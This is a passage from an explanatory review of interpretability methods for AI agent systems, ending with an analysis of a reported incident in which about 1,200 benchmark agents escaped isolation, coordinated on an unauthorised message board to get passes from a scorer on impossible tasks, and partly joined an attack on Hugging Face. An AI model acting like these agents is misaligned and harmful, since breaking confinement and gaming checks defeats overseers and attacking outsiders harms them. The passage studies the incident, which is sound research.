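Several papers from 2026 call for explanations that cover a whole agent system. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, want developers to build interpretability into every stage, from forming a goal to evaluating the outcome. Their paper is a review with suggestions for research, so it offers no evidence that such explanations would find causes existing methods miss.

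In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that combines an explanation with the evidence it refers to and a way to check it. For an agent, the evidence includes tool calls and snapshots of the agent's state, and the checks include replaying the run. They tested one part of this on two agent benchmarks. A language model read each trajectory without being told whether it had succeeded, and marked which rules of good behaviour the agent had broken. Inconsistent tracking of the task's state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and runs with this problem were 49% less likely to succeed.

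Chaduvula and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the probability of success, but they compare different runs, and hard tasks could cause both the inconsistencies and the failures. To test whether inconsistency causes failure, researchers would have to correct the agent's record of the task partway through and measure whether success rises. The method identifies which rule an agent broke in a particular run, which gives a developer a place to intervene. Its scope explicitly excludes the network's internals.

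Aghzal and colleagues want to connect the two levels. In their position paper, they recommend finding candidates with behavioural and correlational methods, then testing them with targeted causal experiments. They also call for a benchmark that specifies an environment, a distribution of trajectories and the true cause of each failure, because none exists for interpretability research on agents. Their later case study refers to a framework with multiple levels of attribution but tests only the mechanistic level, so the combination remains a proposal. The diagnostic for memory failures described earlier is closer to a working example, because it uses activations to locate the failure at a stage of the agent's loop, and its developers compared it with a model that read the log.

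The hotel example suggests how a researcher could combine the levels of analysis. The log narrows the search to a few calls, and changes to the store and the code show whether the scaffold matters. Patching is worth the effort only after the researcher has found a context in which the model's choice changes the outcome. Methods for tracing failures this way are still hard to compare. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks lack shared targets, labels for individual components and common evaluation rules.

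### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over five days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how they coordinated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which is based on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs.

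Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and their goal was to get a pass from the automated scorer anyway. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board. Agents with the same task formed teams, and dozens or hundreds with different tasks worked on larger projects that could help all of them. They developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work.

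One agent had an unusually large role. It arrived about ten hours after the board began, with the same task as the board's founder, which sent it a summary of the research so far. It then assigned work to hundreds of other agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it.

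The coordinator can be part of the mechanism by which a particular agent came to do a particular job, because its message is a causal step between the plan and the work. The assignment data are evidence against locating the mechanism of coordination as a whole in the coordinator. About 90% of assignments came from other agents, and 21 of the 30 sampled runs had received no work from the coordinator, even indirectly. With only 30 runs, the true share that did receive such work could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator may also have influenced agents in ways that assignment counts don't measure, for example by spreading a convention.

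The counts also can't show whether the coordinator was necessary. To find out, researchers would have to rerun the system without it, and another agent might well take over. Some evidence suggests that roles were replaceable. The agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and the founder of the main board had named the coordinator as its successor.

Another reason to doubt that the coordinator was special is that the weights and the context fix a call's output distribution, so agents running on the same weights can take different roles only because of their contexts or chance in sampling. The agents in this incident ran on several models, so the coordinator's weights may have mattered. But its task, when it arrived and what it had read on the board set it apart from agents with the same weights.

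Some of the apparent coordination may be coincidence, since agents with the same weights and similar impossible tasks could behave alike without communicating. But coincidence can't explain everything METR found. Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task in order to produce information for the others, which makes little sense unless the others would receive it. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone.

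Most likely, each network supplied the tendency to respond to requests and share results, and the messages on the board determined who did what. Patching activations in one agent could help explain why it accepted an assignment, but not why the assignment existed, because the reasons for that were in other agents' runs and reached this agent only as text.

This account comes from a single incident. The data lacked a small fraction of the communication, and the rest was so extensive that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Estimates such as the coordinator's 10% may therefore be off. A more direct test would take saved contexts from many agents, remove the coordinator's assignments from some of them or swap in assignments meant for other agents, and measure how often the agents still do the same work.
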